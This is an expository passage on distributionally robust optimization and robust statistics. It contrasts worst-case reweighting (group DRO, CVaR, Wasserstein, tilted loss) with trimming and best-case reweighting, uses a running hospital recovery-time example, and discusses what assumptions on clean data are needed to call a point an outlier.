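With the 50 labelled as one group and the other nine values as another, group DRO gives an estimate of just under 30 days. The 50 gets half the weight, as it does under CVaR with α = 0.2. Group DRO splits the other half equally among the nine ordinary patients, whereas CVaR gives it all to the patient who took 8 days.

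In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) train models by keeping a running weight for each group in the training data. Each step raises the weights of groups with high losses, then updates the model's parameters θ with the new weights. This takes less than 5 percent longer than ordinary training. The method needs group labels during training but not when the model is in use.

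In Wasserstein DRO, the adversary moves points instead of reweighting them. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one into the other. With a radius of one day, the adversary could raise all ten recovery times by a day, or raise only the 50-day time to 60 days. Total variation distance ignores how far the mass travels.

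A Wasserstein ball can therefore include distributions with patients unlike any in the sample, which a reweighting adversary cannot produce. But Duchi and Namkoong note that Wasserstein problems are computationally tractable only under restrictive conditions, while divergence balls remain practical for large data sets.

### Groups that shrink when a model serves them badly

Hashimoto and colleagues applied DRO to a problem in which the model causes the distribution shift. For example, people who get poor results from a speech recognizer may stop using it. If the company retrains on data from its remaining users, the next version has fewer examples from that group and may serve it even worse.

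In their model of this process, each group keeps a fraction of its users in each round and gains a fixed number of new ones. The fraction it keeps falls as its expected loss rises. Average-loss training can be unstable in this model even when it starts out fair. For example, suppose two equally large groups have true values of −1 and 1, the loss is squared error, and the fraction exp(−loss) of users stay. The estimate 0 serves both groups equally well, but any small imbalance grows until the estimate favours one group.

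DRO interrupts this process by limiting the loss of every group above a chosen size. If the limit is low enough, enough users stay to keep the group above that size in the next round, so the guarantee still applies.

In a simulation, two groups of 1,000 new users each arrived every round, and a single linear classifier could classify both well. With average-loss training, random fluctuations eventually favoured one group, and on most runs the other group's accuracy fell quickly after about 300 rounds. With chi-square DRO, that group's accuracy stayed at about 80 percent, and it was still 75 percent when the minority group made up only 1 percent of the data.

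They also tested a text-autocomplete system on people. They trained simple word-prediction models on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English, mixed in five proportions. They used both average-loss training and DRO on each mixture, which produced ten systems. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each retyped ten tweets from one dialect using one of the systems. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. The survey collected 1,000 sets of answers, 50 for each combination of system and dialect.

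DRO raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 70 to 85 percent, with only slight losses for the majority. The ratings came from real people, but the researchers simulated changes in the number of users over time, using curves fitted to those ratings, because a live experiment would have been too expensive. They also assigned workers to a dialect instead of recruiting people who spoke it.

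Hashimoto and colleagues warn against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, since the high-loss group that DRO finds may not have suffered discrimination. They also say that DRO "runs counter to classical robust estimation", because an adversary can create high-loss points that look like a minority group. They leave open whether an algorithm can be fair to unknown groups and also resist outliers.

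### Uniform performance on real data

Duchi and Namkoong study how well DRO protects groups that the training data doesn't identify. They prove that, for data from several groups with different means, as α shrinks to zero the CVaR estimate moves from the overall mean towards the centre of the smallest ball containing all the group means. For groups centred on 10 and 50 days, that centre is 30 days. An analyst who knew the groups and wanted to minimize the largest group loss would choose the same point.

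If a linear model is correct and its errors are symmetric with a single peak, the true coefficients minimize both the average loss and DRO's worst-case loss. With a finite sample, however, DRO may estimate these coefficients less precisely than least squares does.

One of their experiments replaced up to 10 percent of a training set of 60,000 handwritten digits with typewritten ones, without labeling which were typewritten. With 10 percent typewritten digits, average-loss training misclassified 2.1 percent of new typewritten digits, compared with 0.61 percent for chi-square DRO. With 1 percent, the error rates were 6.01 and 5.18 percent, and chi-square DRO lowered the error on the digit 9, one of the hardest, from 10.73 to 5.81 percent. It raised the error on handwritten digits by at most 0.2 percentage points.

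DRO helped little when the training set contained no typewritten digits, because reweighting can emphasize unusual examples only if the sample includes some. It reduced the overall error on typewritten digits only from 17.35 to 16.78 percent and increased the error on the digit 6.

In another test, models had to tell apart 120 dog breeds, and a prediction counted as correct if the right breed was among the top five guesses. With DRO, accuracy on each model's hardest breed rose from 3 to 17 percent. Accuracy over all breeds also rose, from 28 to 38 percent, which does not follow from the min-max argument. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that DRO helped by reducing overfitting, so this test is little evidence of whether protecting hard cases is valuable in itself.

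They also worked out how much extra data this protection requires. If f grows like tᵏ for large t, the error in the worst-case objective falls like n^(−1/2) when k is at least 2, apart from logarithmic factors. For k = 1.5 it falls like n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes about eight times as much data instead of four. They prove that no other method can do better in general. A smaller k allows more extreme weights, and the worst case then depends on events so rare that a moderate sample may contain none of them.

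### When the worst case changes nothing

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, found that worst-case reweighting within a divergence ball can be useless for classification. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the adversary can only raise the total weight on the errors. The worst-case error rate then rises with the ordinary error rate until the worst-case rate reaches 100 percent, so up to that point both rank classifiers in the same order.

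For CVaR, the worst-case error rate is the ordinary rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose a minority makes up 20 percent of the population. Classifier A is wrong for half of the minority and never for anyone else, so its overall error rate is 10 percent. Classifier B is wrong for 11 percent of each group. With α = 0.2, the worst-case error rate is 50 percent for A and 55 percent for B, so the analyst would choose A, even though B is much better for the minority. Both figures are valid upper bounds on the minority's error rate, but B's is five times the actual rate.

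In practice, training uses a smooth loss such as the logistic loss, which assigns different losses to different errors. Hu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, DRO with common smooth losses still yields the classifier with the lowest error rate on the training distribution. With limited data and a limited model, they show that the DRO solution is also a stationary point of average-loss training with a steeper loss, which makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers.

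They compared the methods in twelve tests on eight data sets, using linear models and a KL ball. Ordinary DRO had a higher average error than average-loss training in all twelve tests, and a lower worst error under changes in the proportions of classes or subclasses in only two. To fix this, they let the adversary change only those proportions, which is a form of group DRO. This reduced the worst error in eleven of the twelve tests but usually raised the average error. On a letter-recognition task, for example, the worst error fell from 36.6 to 22.5 percent while the average error rose from 14.3 to 19.3 percent.

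Hashimoto and colleagues replied that the worst-case loss is still a valid upper bound, and that it can be nearly tight when losses vary much more between groups than within them. The digit experiment also shows that DRO can improve a classifier. The classifier was linear in a fixed set of features, so it had to trade errors on some inputs against errors on others, and changing the weights changed that trade-off. A model that can represent any function can choose its prediction separately for each input, so it faces no such trade-off. But the result on error rates holds for any model, so an analyst without group labels gains nothing by using the worst-case error rate to choose between classifiers.

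### Networks that fit every training point

Large neural networks can often fit their whole training set. Every training loss is then close to zero, so any weighted average of the losses is too, and the adversary can barely raise it by changing the weights. Sagawa and colleagues showed that this can make group DRO ineffective even when the labels are correct.

The experiments used three data sets in which a misleading clue usually predicts the answer. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognize blond hair, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction.

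With standard settings, average-loss training and group DRO both fitted at least 99 percent of the training examples in every group. On CelebA, both methods had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1 percent. On MultiNLI, average-loss training reached 65.7 percent and group DRO reached 66.4 percent. On Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group test accuracy from 60.0 to 76.9 percent, so it can still help when a model fits the training data almost perfectly.

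The remedy was to keep the networks from fitting every training example. With a much stronger penalty on large parameters, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.6 percent for group DRO and 21.3 percent for average-loss training. On CelebA the figures were 86.7 and 37.8 percent. The penalty did not help on MultiNLI, but stopping training early did. Group DRO then reached 77.7 percent there, compared with 66.0 percent for average-loss training. Average accuracy fell by one to three points with early stopping.

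Average-loss training did worse on the rare groups under the stronger penalty than under standard settings. When a network cannot fit every example, the average loss is lowest if the errors fall on the rare groups. Group DRO shifts the errors by giving more weight to the groups with the highest loss, but it can do this only when the network cannot fit every example.

### DRO as training on a different data set

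Because the adversary only changes weights, the effect of DRO can resemble that of rebalancing the data set. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, prove that, under mild conditions, every local minimum of group DRO is a stationary point of the average loss on some mixture of the groups. In the recovery-time example, if the hospital added eight copies of the 50-day record, it would have nine slow patients and nine ordinary ones. The plain mean would then be 30 days, almost exactly the group DRO estimate.

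The right mixture is usually unknown until someone has solved the DRO problem. Sagawa and colleagues tried the obvious guess, giving every group the same total weight, and tuned all the methods over the same range of settings. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group.

| Data set | Average-loss training | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
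| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Weighting the groups equally gave most of the benefit on the two image data sets but hurt performance on MultiNLI, where it overemphasized a rare group at the expense of others. The weight a group needs depends on its size and on how hard it is to fit.

For nonconvex losses, suitable weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which the best θ has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but minimizing any weighted average of the losses gives a θ with a worst-case loss of 1. Słowik and Bottou accept that this can happen, because a stationary point need not be a minimum. They argue that the usual DRO algorithms would not find such a solution either, so in practice these algorithms differ little from average-loss training on a well-chosen mixture.

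Słowik and Bottou's more serious concern is that DRO compares the raw losses of different groups. If one group's photographs come from a bad camera, its loss will be high whatever the model does. DRO will then train almost entirely for that group, even when small gains there cause large losses for everyone else. Słowik and Bottou therefore subtract a calibration constant from each group's loss before taking the maximum. A natural choice is the lowest loss that the same kind of model can reach when trained on that group alone. DRO then minimizes the largest amount by which any group's loss exceeds its lowest achievable loss.

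To choose these constants, the analyst must judge which differences between groups are acceptable. Słowik and Bottou prove that every local minimum of the average loss, on any mixture of the groups, is also a local minimum of the DRO objective for some set of constants. They recommend training a separate model for each group first. If a group's best separate model is unacceptable, no choice of weights will produce a shared model that serves that group well, and the analyst needs better data or a different kind of model.

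## How the two strategies weight the same high-loss point

Worst-case reweighting, as used in distributionally robust optimization (DRO), and trimming can share the same weighted loss, q₁ · ℓ(θ, z₁) + … + qₙ · ℓ(θ, zₙ), and the same set of allowed weights. DRO chooses θ to minimize the loss under the weights that make it largest, while trimming minimizes the loss over θ and the weights together. Whether the high-loss point gains or loses weight then depends only on whether the weights are chosen to maximize or minimize the loss.

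In *Distributionally Favorable Optimization*, Jiang and Xie (2021) turned the minimizing version into a general framework and showed that many classical robust estimators are special cases of it.

### Best-case weights that trim

Suppose no point's weight may exceed 1/((1 − ε)n). With ten points and ε = 0.1, the cap is 1/9, so at least nine points must have some weight. For any given θ, the weighted loss is lowest when the nine best-fitted points each have weight 1/9 and the tenth has none. The lowest mean squared loss over all θ is 1.33, reached by dropping the 50 and setting θ = 10, so the estimate is 10 days. This is least trimmed squares again, which *The Trimmed Lasso* (2017) describes as "min-min" robustness.

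If an adversary chooses from the same set of weights to maximize the loss, the problem becomes CVaR with α = 0.9. The adversary drops the best-fitted value, 12, and the estimate is 14.2 days. The weight of the 50 rises only from 0.1 to the cap of 0.111. The CVaR estimate of 29 days needs α = 0.2, which lets a single point have half the total weight.

Best-case reweighting gives useless answers if two points can share all the weight. Any two patients with the same recovery time then fit perfectly, so 9, 10 and 11 days all have a best-case loss of zero. Without any cap on the weights, 50 days does too. The budget for best-case reweighting should therefore be close to the share of bad data, while the budget for CVaR depends on how small a group the analyst wants to protect.

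Jiang and Xie also consider problems other than data fitting. They mainly study scenarios in which some decision has an enormous or infinite cost, even if the scenario is genuine. In one example, a planner pays for a quantity x of at least 1, then observes a standard normal variable ξ and pays for a further quantity y, which must satisfy |ξ| · y ≥ x and cannot exceed 10. If ξ is within 0.1 of zero, no permitted y is large enough. This happens about 8 percent of the time and makes the expected cost infinite. Best-case reweighting drops those scenarios, and the lowest expected cost is then 3.05.

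The dropped scenarios lie in the middle of the bell curve, so a rule based on distance from the mean would not flag them as outliers. They are also real, so by dropping them the planner has accepted having no plan for 8 percent of cases, rather than corrected bad data.

### The median as a best case

Best-case reweighting can also turn squared loss into the median. Jiang and Xie showed this with weights ω₁, …, ωₙ that are positive but need not sum to one. They must instead satisfy

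1/ω₁ + … + 1/ωₙ = n².

Equal weights of 1/n meet this condition. Write rᵢ = zᵢ − θ for the residuals. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

(Σ |rᵢ|)² = (Σ √ωᵢ |rᵢ| · 1/√ωᵢ)² ≤ (Σ ωᵢrᵢ²) · (Σ 1/ωᵢ) = n² · Σ ωᵢrᵢ².

The weighted squared loss is therefore at least the square of the mean absolute residual, with equality when each ωᵢ is proportional to 1/|rᵢ|. (If a residual is zero, the loss only approaches this bound as that residual's weight grows without limit.) With the best weights, minimizing the loss is equivalent to minimizing the mean absolute residual, which the median does.

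At θ = 10, the absolute residuals of the recovery times add up to 48, so their mean is 4.8. The 50 has a weight of 4.8/(10 × 40) = 0.012, while each 9 has a weight of 0.48. A point's pull on the estimate is its weight times its residual, which is 0.48 for the 50 and for each 9. A point twice as far away gets half the weight, so distance makes no difference to its pull.

### One parameter with two signs

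Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, replace the average loss with the tilted loss

(1/t) · log[(1/n) · (exp(tℓ₁) + … + exp(tℓₙ))].

The gradient of the tilted loss with parameter t is a weighted average of the gradients of the individual losses ℓᵢ, with weights proportional to exp(tℓᵢ). A positive t gives high-loss points more weight, and a negative t gives them less. The tilted loss approaches the average loss as t approaches zero, the largest loss as t goes to infinity, and the smallest loss as t goes to negative infinity.

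For positive t, these are the exponential weights of KL-based DRO, with γ = 1/t. A standard identity makes the connection exact. Let K(q) be the KL divergence of the weights from equal weights. The tilted loss is then

- the maximum over q of Σ qᵢℓᵢ − K(q)/t, if t is positive, and
- the minimum over q of Σ qᵢℓᵢ + K(q)/|t|, if t is negative.

Changing the sign of t from positive to negative means the weights are chosen to minimize the weighted average loss instead of maximizing it, with the same penalty for unequal weights. With t = 0.01, the estimated recovery time is 27.4 days and the 50-day observation has 44 percent of the weight. With t = −0.01, the estimate is 10 days and that observation has about one part in 80 million of the weight.

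Li, Beirami and colleagues took the drug-discovery data that Diakonikolas and colleagues had used for Sever, replaced some of the training targets with random numbers, and tested negative tilts on it. The table gives the root-mean-square error on clean test data. The last row gives the error for average-loss training on the clean examples alone, which an analyst could not do in practice.

| Method | 20% noise | 40% noise | 80% noise |
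|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 1.87 | 2.83 | 4.74 |
| Huber loss | 1.16 | 1.78 | 4.74 |
| Tilted loss, t = −2 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.68 |
| Clean examples only | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.04 |

The noise was random, so the 80 percent of targets that were bad had no relation to the inputs, and only the other 20 percent of examples had a consistent pattern. No method could cope with an adversary who controlled 80 percent of the data. The benefit was smaller on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. With 40 percent noise, tilting raised accuracy from 71.9 to 76.8 percent, compared with 75.0 percent for the best competing method.

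The analyst still has to choose the sign of the tilt. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2025) found a negative tilt better for regression with outliers and a positive one better for a classifier meant to detect outliers, and it calls for methods that choose the tilt automatically. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) proposes such a method and tests it on logistic regression with simulated outliers. The researchers know that those outliers are errors, but the hospital does not know whether the 50 are.

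### Paying to move weight or points

Blanchet and colleagues trace the optimistic approach in operations research to Rockafellian relaxation, named after R. Tyrrell Rockafellar. The analyst treats the given problem as one of a family of slightly altered problems and minimizes over both θ and the alteration, usually with a penalty on the alteration.

*Mitigating the Impact of Labeling Errors on Training via Rockafellian Relaxation* (2024) applies this idea to the weights of training examples. Suppose there is a penalty of γ for each unit of weight moved. Moving a unit from a point with loss ℓ to the best-fitted point, with loss ℓ_min, reduces the weighted loss by ℓ − ℓ_min, so the move lowers the total only if ℓ is more than γ above ℓ_min. Every point above that threshold loses all its weight, and if there are none, the weights stay equal. With γ = 100 and θ = 10, the point at 50 loses its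 tenth of the weight to the three points at 10. The analyst has to choose how large a loss counts as suspicious, but doesn't have to specify the number of outliers.

*Rockafellian Relaxation and Stochastic Optimization under Perturbations* (2022) tested a similar method on 18,623 images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2, some with randomly chosen wrong labels. The method was clearly more accurate than average-loss training when at least half of the labels were wrong, but the advantage disappeared at low levels of corruption. The highest level in the main comparison was 65 percent. Even at that level, if the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other two digits, the correct label is still the most common one for each digit, at 35 percent against 32.5 percent for each wrong label.

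An optimistic method can also move the points, as Wasserstein DRO does, but to lower the loss rather than raise it. *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport*, by Blanchet, Li and colleagues, limits the total transport cost and makes the cost of each move a concave function of distance, such as its square root. With that cost and absolute loss, moving the 50 to 10 has a transport cost of √40 ≈ 6.3 and reduces the total error by 40 days. Moving all the other values to 10 has a transport cost of 6.8 and reduces the error by only 8 days, so the method moves the 50 first.

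If the cost were the square of the distance, it would be 1,600 for moving the 50 to 10, compared with 12 for all the others. A limited budget would then shift ordinary points as well. In a simulated regression with squared costs, the clean and corrupted points moved towards each other and the fitted line was wrong. With concave costs, only the outliers moved. On option-price data, the concave version produced volatility surfaces 30.4 percent smoother than the baseline methods did and lowered the average percentage error by 6.3 percent.

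The next table compares the methods that change weights. The median's weights do not sum to one, so its entry is not a share of the total.

| Method | Weight of the 50 | Estimate in days |
|---|---|---|
| Best-case reweighting, ε = 0.1 | 0 | 10 |
| Rockafellian relaxation, γ = 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Tilted loss, t = −0.01 | 0.00000001 | 10 |
| Huber's estimator, c = 1.5 | 0.004 | 10.2 |
| Median | 0.012 | 10 |
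| Average-loss training | 0.100 | 14 |
| CVaR, α = 0.9 | 0.111 | 14.2 |
| Tilted loss, t = 0.01 | 0.44 | 27.4 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0.50 | 29 |

### Why optimism is harder to compute

If the loss is convex in θ, so is the weighted loss for any fixed weights. DRO takes the largest of these weighted losses at each θ, and the maximum of convex functions is convex. Best-case reweighting takes the smallest, and the minimum of convex functions usually isn't convex.

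For the recovery times with a cap of 0.2, minimizing the best-case loss gives two equally good solutions with a worse estimate between them. The loss is 0.24 both at θ = 9.6, where the 9s and 10s have all the weight, and at θ = 10.4, where the 10s and 11s have it. At θ = 10, halfway between, the loss is 0.40. Likewise, the tilted loss is convex for positive t, but with t = −0.01 it has a second local minimum at 50 days.

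Once a convex loss starts to rise, it must keep rising at least as fast. A method that ignores very distant points needs a loss that levels off, so its loss cannot be convex. Huber's loss grows linearly for large residuals, which is the slowest growth convexity allows. *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares* (2026) derives the loss that results from choosing optimally how to treat each point in one version of trimming. This loss is quadratic for small residuals, then flattens, and is constant for large ones.

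For a fixed θ, the analyst can find the best weights by sorting the losses, and for fixed weights the problem is an ordinary weighted fit. Solving for both together is hard because there are about 17 trillion ways to drop ten points out of a hundred. Alternating between the two steps never increases the loss, but it can stop at a solution that is not the best one. On the ten recovery times, starting from the mean of 14, it works in the first round, which drops the 50 and moves the estimate to 10.

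Jiang and Xie (2024) report in *On Tractability, Complexity, and Mixed-Integer Convex Programming Representability of Distributionally Favorable Optimization* that best-case problems are NP-hard in general, and they give conditions that separate the tractable cases from the intractable ones. They also show how to rewrite best-case problems with integer variables so that standard solvers can handle them, although these solvers can be very slow on large data sets.

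### The order of moves

Blanchet and colleagues model the difference in timing between contamination and shift as a game between the analyst and nature. In DRO, the analyst moves first and must prepare for nature's worst reply, whereas with contamination, the analyst moves second and sees what nature has done.

Moving second can be a large advantage. Suppose a hospital serves either a town where everyone recovers in 10 days or one where everyone needs 50. If it learns which town it serves before quoting a recovery time, it can quote the right one and have zero loss. If it has to quote first, its best worst-case choice is 30 days, which gives a squared loss of 400 in either town.

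But the hospital benefits only because it can see which town it has. An analyst with the ten recovery times knows that any contamination has already happened, but cannot see whether the data contain a typing error. The usual standard for judging robust estimators does not assume that the analyst can see this. As Blanchet and colleagues describe it, the analyst first fixes a procedure for turning data into an estimate, and the procedure is then judged under the contamination that is worst for it. Huber's 1964 calculation followed the same order.

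The order of moves is therefore a reason to look for the clean distribution, but it does not show that the lowest-loss candidate is clean.

### What the optimistic problem guarantees

Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, object that best-case reweighting is "antithetical to a robust formulation". The worst-case loss is an upper bound on the loss under every allowed weighting, so a low value guarantees a low loss under all of them. The best-case loss is a lower bound, so it can be low even when the loss under another allowed weighting is high. At θ = 10 the best-case loss is 1.33, but if the 50 is a real patient's value, the average loss over the ten patients is 161. Chan and colleagues add that supporters of best-case reweighting defend it by its resemblance to established robust estimators instead of deriving its protection from first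 principles. They trace the conflict between the two traditions to a lack of assumptions about the clean distribution.

The objection is correct when a cap is the only constraint on the best-case weights. In the earlier example, there are 10,000 patient records with 100 measurements each, and the 1,000 bad records lie 10 units out in a single direction. More than 1,000 good records are farther out than that. Best-case reweighting with ε = 0.1 drops the 1,000 records farthest from its estimate, all of which are good. The bad share rises from 10 to 11 percent, and the error of the mean rises from 1 with plain averaging to about 1.1.

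Blanchet and colleagues give a theorem under which the optimistic problem does have a guarantee. The analyst may consider only resilient distributions, whose mean barely moves when someone deletes a small fraction of their mass. (This is the first of the two conditions for stability.) They must also lie within a total variation distance of the sample that is about 2ε when the sample is large. Among these, the analyst picks the distribution and the θ with the lowest expected squared loss. If the clean data have tails no heavier than a normal distribution with scale σ, then with high probability the error is at most a constant times

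σ · (ε√log(1/ε) + √(d/n)),

apart from a small term for the confidence level. The first part matches the smallest error that any method can guarantee for such data, and the second is ordinary sampling error.

Leaving sampling error aside, the clean distribution and the chosen one are both close to the sample, so they share most of their mass. Both are also resilient, so deleting the part they do not share barely moves either mean, and the two means must therefore be close. In the example with 100 measurements, the resilience requirement rules out the set that best-case reweighting kept, because deleting its bad records would move its mean by 1.1.

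This argument works for any resilient distribution near the sample, whether or not it has the lowest loss. The protection therefore comes from restricting the candidates to resilient distributions, and optimism is only a way of choosing among them. Chan and colleagues are largely right, then, but the argument also shows that an optimistic method can be as accurate as any other if the analyst assumes something about clean data.

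Another way to repair the method is to keep the cap and change what the weights minimize. Best-case reweighting with squared loss makes the total variance over all directions small, whereas the weighted form of the filter makes the variance in the worst direction small. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (2026) bounds the error of a mean with capped weights in terms of this worst-direction variance, much as stability does. In the example, the worst-direction variance is about 10.8 with the bad records and about 1 without them.

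## What must be assumed before a point can be called an outlier

Best-case reweighting had a guarantee only when the analyst assumed that clean data are resilient. Chan and colleagues argue that assumptions about the clean distribution also explain why DRO emphasizes distant points while robust statistics suppresses them.

They assume that an adversary may have moved as much as a fraction ε of the clean distribution's mass anywhere, and that the clean distribution may have any shape. Suppose the hospital makes both assumptions about its ten recovery times. The adversary could have planted the 50, but could just as well have planted one of the 10s. Since clean recovery times may follow any pattern, a genuine 50 is no less plausible than a genuine 10. The 50's distance from the other values is therefore no evidence against it, and the hospital cannot reject it. The 50 also has the largest loss,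 so it dominates the worst case.

Robust statisticians accept that some of the data may be corrupt, but they make assumptions about the distribution of the clean data, for example that it is normal or that its variance is below some limit. A point far from the rest is then suspicious, because clean data would rarely contain one.

The argument is sound for contamination. But a hospital that expects its mix of patients to change may want to upweight the 50 even if it knows the record is correct, and the argument does not apply to that use of DRO. It also does not show that any particular assumption is true. Chan and colleagues do not try to justify the structure they impose, and they say that DRO researchers usually leave the clean distribution arbitrary because structure is hard to justify in practice.

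### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose the hospital has so many records that sampling error is negligible. The recovery time is 10 days in 90 percent of them and 50 days in the other 10 percent. In the typing-error world, every patient recovers in 10 days and clerks got a tenth of the records wrong, so the clean mean is 10 days. In the slow-patient world, every record is correct and the clean mean is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 14 days.

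The data are the same in both worlds, so an estimator must return the same number t in both. Its errors, |t − 10| and |t − 14|, add up to at least 4, so at least one is 2 or more. The answer with the smallest worst-case error is 12 days, which gives the 50s half their ordinary weight and is off by 2 days in both worlds. More records would not help, because they would show the same 90 and 10 percent. Nor would choosing at random between 10 and 14, because the expected errors in the two worlds would still add up to 4.

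Without further assumptions, this error has no upper limit. If the odd tenth of the records read 50,010 days, the two clean means would be 10 and 5,010, and every estimator would be off by at least 2,500 in one of the worlds. In *Resilience*, Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017) describe the problem as a game in which Alice adds points to a data set and Bob has to estimate the mean of the original points. If Bob knows nothing about the original points, Alice can add others arbitrarily far away, and he cannot tell whether they were in the original set.

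An adversary who can also delete points may be able to corrupt a sample without leaving any distant points in it. Diakonikolas and Kane give an extreme case, a family of distributions in which one value x has probability ε, no other value ever repeats, and the mean is x. With clean data, the analyst learns the mean as soon as some value occurs twice. An adversary who moves the repeated values elsewhere removes all information about the mean.

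### How large the gap can be

In the slow-patient world, the variance is 0.1 × 36² + 0.9 × 4² = 144, so the standard deviation is 12 days. This standard deviation limits how far apart the two clean means can be.

Take any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and delete a fraction ε of its mass. Suppose the mean of the remaining part is b below μ. The deleted part must balance this, so its own mean is (1 − ε)b/ε above μ. These two differences alone account for a variance of

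ε · ((1 − ε)b/ε)² + (1 − ε) · b² = b² · (1 − ε)/ε,

which cannot exceed σ². Therefore

b ≤ σ · √(ε/(1 − ε)).

With σ = 12 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 12 × 1/3 = 4 days, which equals the gap between the two worlds. The example reaches the limit because all the deleted values are equal and so are all the remaining ones.

The typing-error world is the slow-patient world with a tenth of its patients deleted. The means of two clean distributions can be further apart if neither distribution is a trimmed version of the other. In *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2019) use the fact that any two distributions within total variation distance ε have a common midpoint, which the analyst can reach from either one by deleting a fraction ε of it. Each mean is then at most σ√(ε/(1 − ε)) from the midpoint's mean, so the two means can differ by up to twice that amount.

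For example, suppose that 90 percent of patients take 50 days, and the other 10 percent take 10 days in one world and 90 days in another. The mean is 46 days in the first world and 54 in the second, and the standard deviation is 12 days in both. An adversary who alters a tenth of the records can make one world look like the other, so every estimator of the mean has an error of at least 4 days in one of them.

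### What each assumption buys

The next table gives the error that no estimator can avoid when the analyst must distinguish clean data from data in which an adversary has altered a fraction ε. The fourth moment is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean. A bound on it limits extreme values more tightly than a bound on the variance does.

| Assumption about clean recovery times | Error in days, ε = 10% | Error in days, ε = 1% |
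|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | no limit |
| Standard deviation at most 12 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Fourth moment no larger than a normal distribution's with standard deviation 12 | 3.1 | 0.50 |
| Normal with standard deviation 12 | 1.5 | 0.15 |

Assuming a limit on the variance makes by far the biggest difference, because it makes an otherwise unlimited error finite. Knowing the distribution's exact family reduces the error further, by a factor of less than three when ε is 10 percent and by a factor of eight when ε is 1 percent. These figures follow the error rates that Diakonikolas and Kane report, in which lighter tails permit a smaller error.

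If both worlds may be contaminated, the errors are even larger. The stronger guarantees also require the analyst to know more. For instance, in the version of the problem taught at the University of Washington, the estimator receives both ε and σ along with the data. If the hospital assumes recovery times are normal but a tenth of its patients really are slow to recover, the small errors in the last row no longer apply.

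An assumption about the spread of clean recovery times also limits how many of the 50-day records can be genuine. Suppose the hospital knows that the standard deviation of clean times is at most 3 days, so the variance is at most 9. If a share p of patients really took 50 days and nearly everyone else took 10, the variance would be about 1,600 · p(1 − p), which is at most 9 only if p is below about 0.6 percent. But 10 percent of the records show 50 days, so at least 94 percent of those records must be wrong, though the hospital still cannot tell which ones.

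### A worst case that suppresses outliers

Zhu and colleagues identified a similar problem with DRO in 2019, writing that it "omits the assumptions" that robust statistics places on the clean distribution. An adversary who may choose any nearby distribution tends to push distant points further out, which increases their influence. If the adversary must choose a well-behaved distribution, the same min-max problem resists outliers. Zhu and colleagues state that, with unlimited data, it then gives the best possible worst-case error.

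Suppose the adversary may pick any distribution within total variation distance 0.1 of the 90 and 10 percent data, and the hospital knows only that nobody takes more than a year to recover. The adversary then changes the 50-day recoveries to 365 days, and the estimate with the smallest worst-case squared loss is 45.5 days. With a two-year limit, it would be 82 days. The estimate depends mostly on the assumed limit, even though no patient in the data comes near it.

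If we also assume that the clean standard deviation is at most 3 days, the adversary can no longer use a large group of very slow patients. The worst remaining options are a tenth of patients at 20 days or a tenth at 0 days, which shift the estimate by the same amount in opposite directions. The best estimate is therefore 10 days, and the 50-day values do not affect it. This is still a worst-case procedure, but the assumption has narrowed the set of cases it considers.

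A narrower set of candidates gives a tighter bound on the loss, provided that the clean distribution is still in it.

### The smallest set of credible answers

Chan and colleagues ask how small the set of candidates can be. They retrace the path from clean distribution to sample, with one allowance for each step. Write P_θ for the clean distribution with parameter θ. Their confidence set contains every θ for which some distribution Q satisfies both

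- TV(Q, P_θ) ≤ ε, so that contamination could have turned P_θ into Q, and
- KL(sample, Q) ≤ ρ, so that Q could plausibly have produced the sample.

TV is the total variation distance. The KL divergence matters because the probability that n draws from Q look like a given data set is roughly exp(−n · KL). Allowing divergences up to ρ therefore keeps the probability of missing the true θ to about exp(−ρn). With ten observations and ρ = 0.43, that would be about 1.4 percent, although the result strictly applies only to large samples.

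Chan and colleagues prove that the set is minimal, meaning that any other confidence set with the same guarantee must contain it for every possible data set, provided the other set varies continuously with the data. Suppose another such set excludes some θ that theirs includes. Then some contaminated version Q of P_θ has a divergence of at most ρ from the data. By continuity, the other set also excludes θ for all sufficiently similar data sets. Samples from Q fall among those data sets with probability at least about exp(−ρn), so the other set excludes θ too often to meet the guarantee.

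With continuous data, the minimal set may be empty, because the KL divergence between a finite sample and a continuous distribution is infinite. A slightly larger set, which lets the analyst first shift the sample a little, has the guarantee and shrinks to the minimal set as the permitted shift goes to zero.

The theorem holds whether or not the analyst assumes a family of distributions. Without that assumption, the set contains every mixture that puts weight 1 − ε on the sample and weight ε on a single value, however remote. No continuous method with the same guarantee can exclude these mixtures, so DRO is cautious because it assumes nothing about the distribution's shape. An analyst who assumes a normal family can rule out these mixtures as candidates for the clean distribution, because they are not normal.

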